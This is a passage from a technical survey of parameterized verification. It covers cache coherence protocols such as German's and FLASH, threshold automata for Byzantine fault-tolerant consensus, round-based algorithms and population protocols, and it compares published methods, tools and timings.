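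The cache coherence protocol of Stanford's FLASH multiprocessor is even harder to verify. If another cache has modified the block, the home node forwards the request to that cache, which sends the data directly to the requester. But that cache may have written the block back to memory while the forwarded request was in transit, and the transaction must then be aborted. In the version that McMillan verified, the home node also sends data to a writer before the other caches have discarded their copies. Some caches can therefore read old data for a while, so the rule that no shared copy exists alongside a modified one does not hold. McMillan had to specify which write each reader should see.

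Chou and colleagues counted the reachable states of both directory protocols, after symmetry reduction.

| Nodes | German | FLASH |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 852 | 6,336 |
| 3 | 5,235 | 1,083,603 |
| 4 | 28,088 | 67,540,392 |

They judged that a search of FLASH would barely be possible with five nodes and impossible with six.

The usual test cases for mutual exclusion are Lamport's bakery algorithm and Szymanski's algorithm. In Szymanski's algorithm, agents gather in a waiting room and a door closes behind each group.

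### Snoopy protocols

*Rapid Parameterized Model Checking of Snoopy Cache Coherence Protocols* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2003) relies on a feature that most snoopy protocols share. A cache's states can be ranked by how exclusive its hold on a block is, for example from invalid to shared to modified. Some broadcasts move all other valid caches into one state. The rest lower only the caches that rank above the sender's new state.

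Their program describes any number of caches by a pair: the state of the cache that last forced all the others into one state, and the set of states the others can occupy. The three-state protocol starts at (I; {I}). Reads lead to (S; {I}), (I; {I, S}) and (S; {I, S}), and a write always leads to (M; {I}). No other pairs are reachable. Whenever one cache is in M, all the others are in I, so the protocol is safe. With enough caches, a real run can have caches in every state of a pair's set, so the method gives no false alarms.

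Emerson and Kahlon verified eight common snoopy protocols, each in under 0.01 seconds. None needed more than eight pairs, although the worst case can be exponential in the number of states. They suggest that the graphs stay small because broadcasts tend to move caches from many states into a few.

Delzanno had earlier verified the safety of several of these protocols with a backward search, using arithmetic constraints on the number of caches in each state. Emerson and Kahlon object that this search does not finish on some examples and does not produce a run that shows the error.

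Also in 2003, Emerson and Kahlon, in *Exact and Efficient Verification of Parameterized Cache Coherence Protocols*, proved a cutoff of seven caches for a class of snoopy protocols in which a write invalidates all other copies. The cutoff covers both safety and liveness, for properties that concern pairs of caches and do not use the "next" operator. They also proved by hand that runs of German's protocol correspond to runs of a snoopy protocol, which their program then verified in under 0.01 seconds. Chou and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew of a similar reduction for FLASH.

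### Two nodes and everyone else

McMillan's compositional method divides a proof about many nodes into lemmas that a model checker can prove on a small model. Chou and colleagues adapted it to work with any model checker and applied it to German's protocol.

1. Keep the home node and two ordinary nodes, and replace all the others with a single node called Other. The model doesn't record Other's state, so Other can send almost any message at any time.
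2. Run the model checker. At first it finds a false error. Cache A has an exclusive copy and cache B asks for a shared one. Before A gives up its copy, Other sends an acknowledgement for a copy it never had. The home node concludes that nobody has an exclusive copy and grants B's request.
3. Write a *noninterference lemma* that rules this out. When the home node is about to accept such an acknowledgement, no node except the sender has an exclusive copy or is about to receive one.
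4. Forbid Other any move that would violate the lemma, and add the lemma to the properties to prove. Return to step 2.

After two rounds, the model checker proved that no cache has an exclusive copy while another has any copy. Four more rounds proved that the data are correct. The final proof needs only two lemmas.

The argument is sound, although it looks circular because the restricted model is used to prove the lemma that justifies the restriction. Suppose that a lemma fails in some real system, and consider the first time this happens. All the lemmas held until then, so the restricted model permits every move up to and including the one that caused the failure, and the model checker would have found the failure there. Two ordinary nodes are enough because no rule or property of the protocol refers to more than two at once.

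Proving the FLASH protocol correct takes five lemmas and a model with three nodes, which has about 21 million states. Chou and colleagues finished the proof in three days. They spent one day translating McMillan's model, half a day fixing translation errors, half a day building the abstract model and one day finding the lemmas.

An earlier proof by Park and Dill, using the general-purpose theorem prover PVS, took about two weeks. It required an inductive invariant, and the lemmas alone filled 776 lines. McMillan's proof was 30 lines long and took two days, most of which he spent waiting for the model checker. The people who reported these times developed the methods themselves, and Park worked on both the PVS proof and the one at Intel. An engineer new to the method and the protocol might need much longer.

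In both compositional proofs of FLASH, ordinary model checking with up to three or four nodes found the errors in the translated models before the general proof began. The general proof then ruled out errors in systems with more nodes.

The method's reliability also depends on whether a tool or a person builds the abstract model. McMillan's tool chooses from a fixed set of abstractions that are known to be sound. Chou and colleagues built theirs by hand. They described this step as tedious and error-prone, and said that automating it should come first.

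Similar methods have been used on commercial processors. Burenkov and Kamkin developed one that takes the same effort for any number of processors. Burenkov's *A Technique for Parameterized Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols* illustrates it with the protocol of the Elbrus-4C, a Russian processor.

### Invariants without human help

In 2001, Amir Pnueli, Sitvanit Ruah and Lenore Zuck proposed a way to avoid writing lemmas. Their method, *invisible invariants*, computes every state that a small instance can reach and generalises from what one or two agents do there. In the three-state protocol, two caches can only be II, IS, SS or IM. The guess is that this holds for every pair of caches at every size. A theorem gives a size N₀ such that if the guess passes the necessary checks up to N₀, it holds for any number of agents. The invariants are "invisible" because the user never has to read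 them.

German's protocol without its data has N₀ = 4, but Abdulla and colleagues note that the method also needed extra variables in the model. Chou and colleagues doubted that the method would work for FLASH, because the method's theory doesn't seem to allow tables in which nodes store the names of other nodes, and N₀ would probably be much greater than four. They did not report a test.

View abstraction verified German's protocol in 15.3 seconds, while monotonic abstraction had taken three hours and 45 minutes on a slower computer. View abstraction had to raise the view size k to 6, far higher than for most other protocols.

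Other tools run the backward search on logical formulas instead of counter vectors. *Cubicle*, by Sylvain Conchon and colleagues, stores the agents' states in arrays and describes bad configurations with formulas such as "there are two different agents i and j with state[i] = M and state[j] ≠ I". At each step, it computes a formula for the preceding configurations. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether formulas about arrays, numbers and other data can be true, then checks whether this formula covers any configurations not already found. Formulas can refer to data and to particular agents, which counts cannot. In 2013, Conchon and colleagues added a step that guesses invariants, discards any that a small instance violates, and tries to prove the rest for every size. They reported that the extended tool verified the safety of FLASH automatically.

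Li, Cao and Duan also present an automatic proof in *An automatic parameterized verification of FLASH cache coherence protocol*. They say that most earlier work on FLASH combined proof scripts with manual effort.

### Mutual exclusion

Clarke and colleagues used environment abstraction, which follows one agent and summarises the others, to prove safety and liveness for Szymanski's algorithm and the bakery algorithm. They believed this was the first proof of both properties of the bakery algorithm with so little human help. The invisible-invariants method had handled only a version of the bakery algorithm modified to avoid unbounded numbers.

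These proofs assume that an agent checks all the others in a single step. According to Clarke and colleagues, McMillan, Qadeer and Saxe had verified the bakery algorithm without this assumption, but the user had to supply the lemmas. Clarke and colleagues saw that across the field, automatic methods relied on the assumption, while methods that relaxed it tended to need human help.

The table compares results for the main test protocols. The FLASH times cover the whole proof effort, while the others are computing times measured on machines of different speeds.

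| Protocol | Method | Source | Property | Time | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight snoopy protocols | ranked states | Emerson and Kahlon | safety | under 0.01 s each | writing the model |
| German | reduction to a snoopy protocol | Emerson and Kahlon | safety | under 0.01 s | proving the reduction |
| German | view abstraction | Abdulla and colleagues | safety | 15.3 s | writing the model |
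| German | compositional | Chou and colleagues | safety, with data | not reported | two lemmas |
| FLASH | theorem proving | Park and Dill | safety | about two weeks | 776 lines of lemmas |
| FLASH | compositional | McMillan | safety | two days | 30 lines of proof |
| FLASH | compositional | McMillan | liveness | four hours | not reported |
| FLASH | compositional | Chou and colleagues | safety, with data | three days | five lemmas |
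| Szymanski | environment abstraction | Clarke and colleagues | safety | 0.1 s | writing the model |
| Szymanski | environment abstraction | Clarke and colleagues | liveness | 1.82 s | writing the model |
| Szymanski | view abstraction | Abdulla and colleagues | safety | 0.02 s | writing the model |
| Bakery | environment abstraction | Clarke and colleagues | safety | 68.55 s | writing the model |
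| Bakery | environment abstraction | Clarke and colleagues | liveness | 755 s | writing the model |

### Waiting for an answer

Few of the proofs in the table cover liveness, although the first error that model checking found in a cache protocol was a liveness error, according to McMillan. *Using Flow Specifications of Parameterized Cache Coherence Protocols* (2014) explains that the main question for protocol designers is whether every request eventually gets a response. This is hard for existing model checkers to verify, so the paper proves only that German's protocol and FLASH never deadlock. That property is weaker because one cache can still wait forever even without a deadlock.

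McMillan explains why a finite model alone is not enough to prove liveness. If every run of a finite model ends, there is a fixed limit on the number of steps, but the number of steps in a FLASH transaction grows with the number of nodes. Environment abstraction gets around this by adding fairness conditions to the finite model. McMillan's liveness proof for FLASH was shorter than his safety proof, but his paper omits it for lack of space.

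### Models and real hardware

All these results are about models. The FLASH model in the Intel proof was a translation of McMillan's, which was a translation of Park's. It has a single memory address, a simplification McMillan considers harmless. He also replaced a counter of pending invalidations with a set, because his tool could not count a set's members. A proof about such a model does not show that the circuits behave the same way. McMillan notes that his tool can also check whether a circuit implements the model, but in the example he cites, the protocol had been verified only for a fixed number of nodes.

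Some simplifications leave out possible faults. The simplest snoopy models, for example, treat a bus request and its response as a single step. Many real buses separate the two so that other requests can use the bus in between, which adds intermediate states to each cache. Emerson and Kahlon extended their method to such buses in the paper that proved the seven-cache cutoff.

The protocols tested also favour the methods. Snoopy protocols have the ranking that Emerson and Kahlon's method needs, and German's protocol was meant to be short. View abstraction finished almost immediately on most of its test cases but failed on Kanban, a Petri net from another line of work, because it would need a view size of at least 20 and the search became too large.

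## Can agreement be verified when some agents fail or lie?

The proofs about caches and mutual exclusion assume that every agent follows its program. In a database copied across many machines, some machines will crash, and in a blockchain that anyone can join, some may belong to attackers. Fault-tolerant algorithms are designed to keep the correct agents in agreement despite such faults.

An agent with a *crash fault* stops for good. An agent with a *Byzantine fault* may send anything, including different messages to different agents, or nothing. Agreement algorithms that tolerate such faults have three parameters: the number of agents, n; the maximum number of faulty agents the algorithm should tolerate, t; and the actual number of faulty agents, f. The agents' code uses n and t but not f, which no agent knows.

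A *resilience condition* is the required relation between the parameters. For Byzantine faults it is usually n > 3t and t ≥ f. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that agreement is possible only if n > 3t. Verification has to cover every combination of n, t and f that satisfies the condition.

### Thresholds

An agent cannot tell who is lying, so it waits until enough different agents have sent the same message. In a well-known protocol for reliable broadcast among n agents, of which at most t are faulty, an agent that has the message sends an "echo" to all. An agent without the message sends an echo once it has received t + 1 echoes, because at least one must come from a correct agent. An agent accepts the message after n − t echoes, since t agents may stay silent and waiting for more could take forever.

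Disjunctive and conjunctive guards can refer to some agent or to all agents, but not to n − t of them. Igor Konnov, Helmut Veith and Josef Widder introduced *threshold automata* to express such conditions. A threshold automaton is a template with finitely many local states, called locations, and shared variables that count the messages sent. Each rule moves one agent from one location to another. A rule may require that a variable has reached a threshold or is still below it, and it may increment some variables. Thresholds are linear expressions such as n − t − f.

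A configuration consists of the number of agents in each location, the values of the shared variables, and the values of n, t and f. The shared variables start at zero.

For Byzantine faults, the automaton describes only the n − f correct agents and accounts for the liars only in its thresholds. An agent that needs n − t messages may receive f of them from liars, so its rule requires only n − t − f messages from correct agents. The rule allows the agent to move but does not force it to, so the model also covers liars who send a message to one agent and withhold it from another. Agents that crash follow the program until they stop, so the automaton includes them and has a "crashed" location that at most f agents can enter.

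### Why two values cannot both win

*Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) uses *weak consensus* as an example. Each agent starts with 0 or 1 and sends this value to all agents as its vote. An agent accepts a value if it counts at least n − t votes for it, and returns ⊥ ("no result") if neither value has that many. The automaton has six locations and five rules, two for voting and three for the possible results. The variables c₀ and c₁ count the correct agents' votes for each value, and accepting 0 requires c₀ ≥ n − t − f.

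The algorithm must never let one correct agent accept 0 while another accepts 1. For both to happen, c₀ and c₁ must each reach n − t − f. Each correct agent votes once, so there are only n − f correct votes, and

2(n − t − f) ≤ n − f, which is the same as n ≤ 2t + f.

Since f ≤ t, this would mean n ≤ 3t, which the resilience condition rules out.

| n | t | f | Correct votes needed for both values | Correct votes available | Can both win? |
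|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

Suppose there are three agents, where A votes 0, B votes 1 and C lies, telling A "0" and B "1". A counts two votes for 0 and B counts two votes for 1. Both counts reach the threshold of n − t = 2, so A and B accept different values.

### What the proof takes for granted

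In the last row of the table, the number of agents satisfies n > 3t, but there are two liars and the algorithm allows for only one. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016) show in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* that reliable broadcast fails with the same numbers. No correct agent has the message at the start, but the two liars send echoes for it. That is t + 1 echoes, enough for a correct agent to send one too. There are now n − t = 3 echoes, enough for a correct agent to accept a message that no correct agent had at the start.

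A verifier cannot check that the number of faulty agents f stays within the assumed bound t, because that depends on the machines and their owners. The proof also assumes that the correct agents follow the template. An agent with a bug counts as faulty, but if all agents run the same code, one bug can make them all faulty. A robot swarm built to a single design faces the same danger, and it is an open question whether AI agents fail independently enough to justify any particular t.

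The models also assume that messages between correct agents eventually arrive and that agents count each sender only once. A lying agent that could pose as several agents would count as several liars.

### From infinitely many runs to finitely many queries

The number of messages sent never decreases, so a guard of the form "x is at least the threshold" can only change from false to true, and a guard of the form "x is below the threshold" can only change from true to false. If an automaton has k guards, any run therefore splits into at most k + 1 stretches in which no guard changes.

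Within a stretch, swapping moves by different agents doesn't change the configuration at the end. Adjacent uses of the same rule can then be combined into one *accelerated* move, taken by any number of agents at once. If a stretch contains 600 votes for 0 and 400 votes for 1, two accelerated moves have the same effect. Konnov and colleagues report that a stretch needs at most twice as many accelerated moves as the automaton has rules. For weak consensus, that limit is ten, regardless of the number of agents.

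So if there is a violation, there is also a short one. The tool ByMC, the Byzantine Model Checker, lists the possible *schemas*, which are sequences of rules and guard changes that leave open how many agents take each move. For each schema, ByMC uses an SMT solver to check whether any values of n, t, f and the move counts satisfy the resilience condition and produce a violation. Any solution describes a real run. If no schema has a solution, the algorithm is correct for every permitted size. For weak consensus, the solver finds no solution because the inequalities are the same contradictory ones as in the proof by hand.

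Liveness matters especially for these algorithms, because an algorithm that does nothing is safe. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no fault-tolerant consensus algorithm can guarantee both safety and liveness if messages can take arbitrarily long. Liveness proofs therefore need extra assumptions, such as fairness or a source of randomness.

Konnov and colleagues show that, to find liveness violations, it is enough to look for runs that enter a loop and repeat it forever. They assume that agents send no new messages inside loops, so no guard's truth value can change there. This assumption held for all the algorithms they studied.

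Reordering moves needs more care when a violation requires that some location is never empty. If one agent arrives there just before the only other one leaves, swapping these moves would briefly leave the location empty. Konnov and colleagues avoid this by moving the arriving agent's steps to the front. The shortened stretch then has at most six times as many accelerated moves as there are rules.

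### One formula for all runs

Balasubramanian, Esparza and Lazić (2020), in *Complexity of Verification and Synthesis of Threshold Automata*, found a way to avoid listing schemas. They describe all runs with a single formula, which contains an unknown for the number of times each rule is used in each stretch. For each stretch it requires that

- the arrivals at each location minus the departures equal the change in the number of agents there;
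- the shared variables grow by the number of messages sent;
- the guard of every rule used is true;
- every rule used can be reached, through other rules in use, from a location that has an agent at the start.

Any numbers that meet these conditions provably belong to a real run. Similar equations are not enough for rendezvous, because an agent may have to wait for a partner, whereas each agent in a threshold automaton moves alone.

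The formula uses only linear arithmetic and existentially quantified variables, so deciding whether it has a solution is in NP. Coverability is NP-complete, and so is reachability, which here asks only which locations are occupied and which are empty. For rendezvous with a leader, coverability is EXPSPACE-complete and reachability is Ackermann-complete.

The problem is NP-hard because agents can jointly guess a solution to a logical puzzle. For each true-or-false variable, the first agent to choose a value raises a count that blocks the rule for choosing the other value, so all later agents must make the same choice. A final rule becomes available only when the choices satisfy every condition of the puzzle.

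Safety and liveness are also NP-complete if the parameters can be scaled up, meaning that the resilience condition still holds and satisfied guards stay satisfied when n, t, f and the message counts are all multiplied by the same whole number. Balasubramanian and colleagues know of no published algorithm that lacks this property. If every guard also just requires a fixed number of messages, coverability can be decided in polynomial time by collecting the reachable locations one by one, as in leaderless rendezvous.

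An engineer can also leave some numbers in the thresholds blank and ask whether any values make the algorithm correct. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the size of these numbers is limited. It combines a search for suitable thresholds with a check of each candidate for runs that violate the specification.

### Which algorithms the tools can verify

Konnov and colleagues verified both safety and liveness for ten published algorithms, including protocols for broadcast, for committing database transactions and for consensus. An earlier method had verified two of the ten. Balasubramanian and colleagues then compared ByMC with their own program on an updated set of these algorithms, with limits of five hours and 7 GiB of memory. Both programs took less than ten seconds on reliable broadcast. The table shows results for some of the harder algorithms.

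| Algorithm | Locations | Rules | Single formula | ByMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic commit | 77 | 1,031 | 491 s | 1,081 s |
| Asynchronous Byzantine agreement, case 2 | 61 | 425 | 2,857 s | over 5 hours |
| Bosco (one-step Byzantine consensus), case 2 | 40 | 242 | 158 s | 943 s |
| Bosco, modelled by hand | 8 | 20 | 21 s | 510 s |
| Consensus in one communication step, case 1 | 101 | 1,285 | 1,429 s | over 5 hours |
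| Consensus in one communication step, modelled by hand | 9 | 30 | 38 s | over 5 hours |
| Condition-based consensus, case 2 | 73 | 470 | 2,521 s | 37 s |
| Condition-based consensus, case 3 | 304 | 6,928 | out of memory | out of memory |

The cases arise because automatic translation of an algorithm's code can produce several automata. The number of schemas can grow exponentially with the number of guards, which explains much of the difference between the programs. ByMC was much faster on case 2 of condition-based consensus, which has only two schemas, whereas case 2 of Byzantine agreement has more than 3,000.

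Model size also affects checking time. The handmade models of Bosco and one-step consensus are far smaller than the translated ones, and the single-formula program checked them much faster. But a person has to make sure that a handmade model matches the algorithm. Konnov and colleagues point out that programmers also write the running code by hand, with no formal link to the verified design.

Eichler and Jacobs list the Red Belly blockchain's consensus algorithm among those verified with threshold automata, but they give no sizes or times for it.

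### Replacing a verified part with one step

Larger algorithms often use smaller ones as parts. *Graded consensus* runs weak consensus, then has the agents exchange their results and adds a grade showing how strong the support was. *King consensus* uses graded consensus. An ordinary threshold automaton cannot call another, so the model of king consensus must contain full copies of weak consensus and graded consensus.

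Eichler and Jacobs replace a verified part with *synchronous steps*, in which all agents move at once. Weak consensus needs five such steps. In three of them, all agents get the same result, which is accepting 0, accepting 1 or returning ⊥. In the other two, some agents accept 0, or some accept 1, while the rest return ⊥. These mixed results occur when the correct votes for a value fall just short of n − t, so the liars can decide which agents see enough votes. Each step can happen only if the number of agents that started with the value in question is within certain limits.

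A program then checks that the replacement allows every result of the original. If it allows others too, errors may be false alarms.

Adding synchronous steps makes even safety undecidable. In the earlier simulation of a two-counter machine, wrong guesses leave agents in a dead state, and broadcast alone cannot detect this. A synchronous step can require n senders, none of them in the dead state, so it happens only if every guess was right.

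The problem becomes decidable again if the number of synchronous steps is limited. Eichler and Jacobs define *layered* automata, in which every synchronous step moves all agents that are not in final locations to a later layer. With m layers, there can be at most m − 1 such steps, and checking which locations agents can occupy is in NP. All the synchronous models in their case study are layered.

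Replacing the parts reduced the model of king consensus from 13 locations to 4, and the time to check it from 41 seconds to 0.03. The 0.03 seconds leaves out the work of justifying the small model. By the reported times, checking weak consensus, replacing it, checking graded consensus, replacing that with a simplified version and checking king consensus took 5.9 seconds in total, about seven times faster than checking the full model. Comparing the full model directly with the final four-location one took 52 seconds, longer than verifying the full model, so the gain depends on working through the parts in order.

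This is a single case study with a prototype, and it covers only safety. Users have to design the synchronous steps by hand, and the method does not yet support algorithms with many rounds.

### Algorithms that run in rounds

Many consensus algorithms repeat the same exchange until the agents decide. Each agent keeps a round number, which may grow forever, so even a single agent has infinitely many states. Fast agents can also be many rounds ahead of slow ones. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* shows how to describe such algorithms with finitely many counters, although the verification problem is undecidable.

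The reduction relies on the rule that agents use messages from round r only in round r. Suppose agent A is in round 7 while B is still in round 3. B's moves in round 3 don't depend on anything A did in later rounds, so they can come earlier in the run without changing the outcome. Reordering moves this way lets us assume that no agent ever moves to a round below the highest one reached so far. If agents can jump ahead by at most b rounds at a time, only the latest b + 1 rounds can still affect what happens. The reduced system therefore keeps only the counts of agents and messages in those rounds. It also drops the round numbers, since the properties in question do not refer to particular rounds.

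The reduced system satisfies the specification exactly when the original does, whereas earlier methods using layered automata for such algorithms could produce false errors. But verifying systems with finitely many counters is undecidable in general, so a model checker may never finish.

It did finish in all four case studies, which used the existing model checker nuXmv.

| Algorithm | Condition | Locations | Rules | Property | Time |
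|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or, crash faults | n > 2t | 9 | 26 | agreement | 1.4 s |
| Ben-Or, Byzantine faults | n > 5t | 10 | 27 | agreement | 7.0 s |
| Bracha, Byzantine faults | n > 3t | 12 | 31 | agreement | 14.0 s |
| Raft leader election | n > 2t | 11 | 25 | at most one leader | 1.8 s |

When the researchers deliberately weakened a resilience condition or changed an important guard, nuXmv found a violation within seconds.

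The algorithms by Ben-Or and Bracha use random choices so that agents eventually decide with probability one. The models replace each random choice with an arbitrary one, which preserves safety but allows an unlucky sequence of choices to go on forever. nuXmv found such endless runs, and it needed an additional condition to prove that agents decide. Verifying termination with probability one remains future work. Variants of the consensus algorithm Paxos, and blockchain algorithms that record messages in a growing graph, also cannot yet be verified this way, because the number of locations in a round grows with the round number and the reduced system would need infinitely many counters.

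## What can be proved about anonymous agents that meet at random?

Agents in a *population protocol* cannot tell one another apart, and unlike agents in a threshold automaton, they do not know n or t or count how many others have sent a message. Each agent has finitely many states. Agents meet two at a time, and a fixed rule gives both new states that depend only on their old ones. Agents do not choose whom they meet. Dana Angluin and colleagues proposed the model in 2004 with small mobile sensors in mind. It also describes chemical reactions, with molecules as agents and collisions as meetings.

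Anonymous agents that meet at random form a leaderless rendezvous system, and German and Sistla's polynomial-time procedure decides whether an agent in such a system can ever reach a given state. Verifying population protocols is harder. The agents must determine something about their own starting configuration, such as whether at least as many of them started green as red, and a verifier must show that they get it right for every number of agents.

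### Settling on an answer

Each state has an output of yes or no. A crowd has settled on "yes" when every agent's output is yes and no further meetings could change that. A protocol *computes* a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no property of the starting numbers, if the crowd settles on the right answer from every starting configuration.

No useful protocol could work on every run, because the same two agents might meet again and again while the others never meet anyone. The definition of a correct protocol therefore covers only fair runs, in which any configuration that is reachable in one step infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. If each meeting involves two agents picked at random, the run is fair with probability 1. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues show in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols* that if we instead assume only that a message sent infinitely often reaches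 every other agent infinitely often, the agents can find out which kinds of input are present but nothing more.

Agents can settle on an answer without any of them detecting that all have settled. *Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (2026) proves this for protocols that count the agents. Even with a leader, there are ever larger networks on which such a protocol stops with a wrong count, and the probability of this does not shrink as the networks grow.

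### Three against two

A well-known protocol with four states decides a vote between red and green. An agent is either active, written R or G, or passive, written r or g. All agents start active, and they answer with their current colour. Only four kinds of meeting change anything:

1. An active red and an active green agent both become passive: R, G → r, g.
2. An active red agent turns a passive green one red: R, g → R, r.
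3. An active green agent turns a passive red one green: G, r → G, g.
4. A passive green agent turns a passive red one green: g, r → g, g.

The next table follows five agents, three of which start red.

| Meeting | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Green answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | R | R | G | G | 2 |
| 1 and 4 (rule 1) | r | R | R | g | G | 2 |
| 1 and 4 (rule 4) | g | R | R | g | G | 3 |
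| 2 and 5 (rule 1) | g | r | R | g | g | 3 |
| 2 and 4 (rule 4) | g | g | R | g | g | 4 |
| 3 and 1 (rule 2) | r | g | R | g | g | 3 |
| 3 and 2 (rule 2) | r | r | R | g | g | 2 |
| 3 and 4 (rule 2) | r | r | R | r | g | 1 |
| 3 and 5 (rule 2) | r | r | R | r | r | 0 |

Halfway through, four of the five agents give the wrong answer. They recover because rule 1 removes one active agent of each colour and the other rules leave the active agents alone, so the number of active reds minus the number of active greens stays at 1. Eventually no active greens remain, and at least one active red is left that can turn all the others red. In a tie, all active agents cancel out. The last cancellation leaves a passive green agent, and rule 4 then turns everyone green. The protocol computes "at least as many green as red" for every number of agents.

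It can be extremely slow, though. Suppose there are 21 agents and 11 are red. After the last cancellation, one active red agent and 20 passive agents remain, and at least one of the passive agents is green. The active agent turns greens red one at a time, but any passive green can turn any passive red green. If one green is left, 19 possible meetings add another green and only one removes it. When meetings are uniformly random, the agents need more than 10¹⁸ meetings on average to finish, which would take over a century at a billion meetings per second. Without rule 4, they would need fewer than 800 after the last cancellation, but a tie would leave a permanent mixture of answers.

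### Adding and comparing, but not multiplying

Angluin and colleagues proved that such agents can compute exactly the predicates definable in *Presburger arithmetic*, the logic of whole numbers with addition and order but no multiplication of variables. Every such predicate combines threshold and remainder predicates using "and", "or" and "not". A threshold predicate compares a weighted sum of the starting numbers of agents in each state with a constant, as in "at least a fifth of the agents are sick". A remainder predicate holds when such a sum leaves a given remainder after division by a constant, as in "the number of agents is odd".

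Suppose a flock must check whether at least five of its birds are sick. Sick birds start on level 1 and healthy ones on level 0. When two birds meet on the same level from 1 to 4, one of them moves up a level. A bird on level 5 brings every bird it meets up to level 5, and only that level means "yes". Each climb leaves a bird on the level below, so with only four sick birds, none can reach level 5. With at least five, two of the sick birds always share a level until a bird reaches level 5, so one of them can still climb.

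To compute the remainder of a sum, each agent starts with a number. When two active agents meet, one keeps the remainder of their sum and the other becomes passive. Eventually only one active agent is left, which holds the remainder of the total and tells the others the answer. Agents can run two such protocols side by side to combine their results.

The agents can't decide whether the number of red agents is prime, a square or a power of two, or whether it is at most √2 times the number of green agents. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains why the agents can't recognize primes. If infinitely many numbers satisfy a Presburger predicate, they include an infinite arithmetic progression, such as 7, 10, 13, 16 and so on. Every such progression contains numbers that aren't prime, so no Presburger predicate is true of exactly the primes.

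The proof of this limit on what the agents can compute applies to every model in which some agents can run as if the others did not exist.

The limit depends on three assumptions: any two agents may meet, each agent has finitely many states, and the answer must be right with probability 1. If each agent can meet only a bounded number of fixed neighbours, the agents can organise themselves into a Turing machine tape and compute much more. If a small probability of error is acceptable, n agents that meet at random can simulate a simple computer whose memory holds a few numbers of about log n binary digits each, which can test whether n is prime by trying all possible divisors.

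Protocols that use weaker forms of meeting can compute fewer predicates, but they are easier to verify. *Population Protocols* (Esparza, 2021) gives the complexity of checking whether a protocol computes a given predicate.

| What happens in a meeting | What the crowd can compute | Checking correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents can change | all Presburger predicates | as hard as Petri-net reachability |
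| One agent observes the other and reacts at once | anything that depends on counts up to a fixed limit | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent observes the other and may react later | anything that depends on which inputs are present | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, just above NP |

The flock of birds uses only the second kind of meeting. Observation makes verification easier because the copycat argument applies.

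### Why the general problem is so hard

Designers need help with these protocols. Esparza reports that a first attempt is hardly ever correct and compares designing the protocols to writing machine code.

Testing a protocol with a few agents can be very misleading. For some numbers k, a protocol with only about log log k states can decide whether there are at least k agents. It answers "no" in every test with fewer than k agents, so those tests would suggest that it always answers "no".

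Esparza, Pierre Ganty, Jérôme Leroux and Rupak Majumdar proved in 2015 that correctness is decidable, and that deciding it is as hard as exact reachability in Petri nets, a problem with Ackermannian complexity. Coverability is not enough, because a crowd has settled on red only if the number of agents that answer green is exactly zero.

### Checking a protocol with linear constraints

In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) avoided this difficulty by checking two stronger conditions. A protocol that meets both is certain to settle on one answer from each starting configuration. Some protocols that always settle on one answer fail these conditions, but for every Presburger predicate there is a protocol that meets both and computes it.

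The first condition, *layered termination*, makes sure that a crowd can always come to rest, meaning that no meeting changes anything any more. It requires a division of the rules into layers such that

- using only the rules of one layer, a crowd can make finitely many changes;
- once the earlier layers have no applicable rule left, later layers never make one applicable again.

For the majority protocol, rules 1 and 2 form the first layer and rules 3 and 4 the second. If the first layer runs until neither of its rules applies, either only red agents remain, or there are no active reds and the second layer can run to completion without creating active reds. Real runs mix the layers, as the trace did. But from any configuration the agents can reach one where no rule applies, so a fair run must eventually reach one.

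The division is necessary because all four rules together can run forever. Rule 2 turns a passive green agent red, and rule 4 turns it green again, so using each once leaves every count unchanged. A linear program detects such loops with the same kind of balance equations that German and Sistla used. No combination of rules 1 and 2 leaves every count unchanged, because rule 1 permanently reduces the number of active agents and rule 2 only turns agents red.

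The second condition, *strong consensus*, requires that all resting configurations the agents could reach from the same start give the same answer. Exact reachability would be too hard to check, so Blondin and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires the agent counts to balance as in the equations for Petri-net reachability.

These equations ignore the order of events. For example, they allow one active red and one active green agent to both end up passive red, by rule 1 and then rule 2. But after rule 1, no active red agent is left to carry out rule 2. A trap, the kind of condition that heron looks for, rules out this outcome. Whenever rule 1 or rule 2 takes an agent out of R or g, it also puts one into R or g, so once an agent is in either state, some agent always will be. Two passive reds would violate this, because both states would be empty. There are similar conditions for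 sets of states that, once empty, stay empty.

The first condition is in NP. The second is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Blondin and colleagues built a program, Peregrine, that passes both to the SMT solver Z3. They tested it on families of protocols with increasing numbers of states. The table gives the largest protocol in each family that Peregrine finished within the limit of one hour per protocol.

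| Protocol | States | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, four states | 4 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Flock of birds, at least 50 sick | 51 | 1,275 | 182 s |
| Flock of birds, another version, at least 325 sick | 326 | 649 | 3,471 s |
| Weighted sum below a constant | 76 | 2,148 | 2,376 s |
| Remainder after division by 70 | 72 | 2,555 | 3,177 s |

Earlier automatic checks covered only some starting configurations, for protocols with at most nine states and 28 rules. Peregrine covered all starting configurations, often in less time than the earlier tools needed for a single large one. The times in the table are for proving that the agents always settle on one answer. Peregrine also proved that this answer is correct for almost every protocol it finished, but it ran out of time doing so on the protocol for the remainder after division by 70.

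### Proofs that come with a certificate

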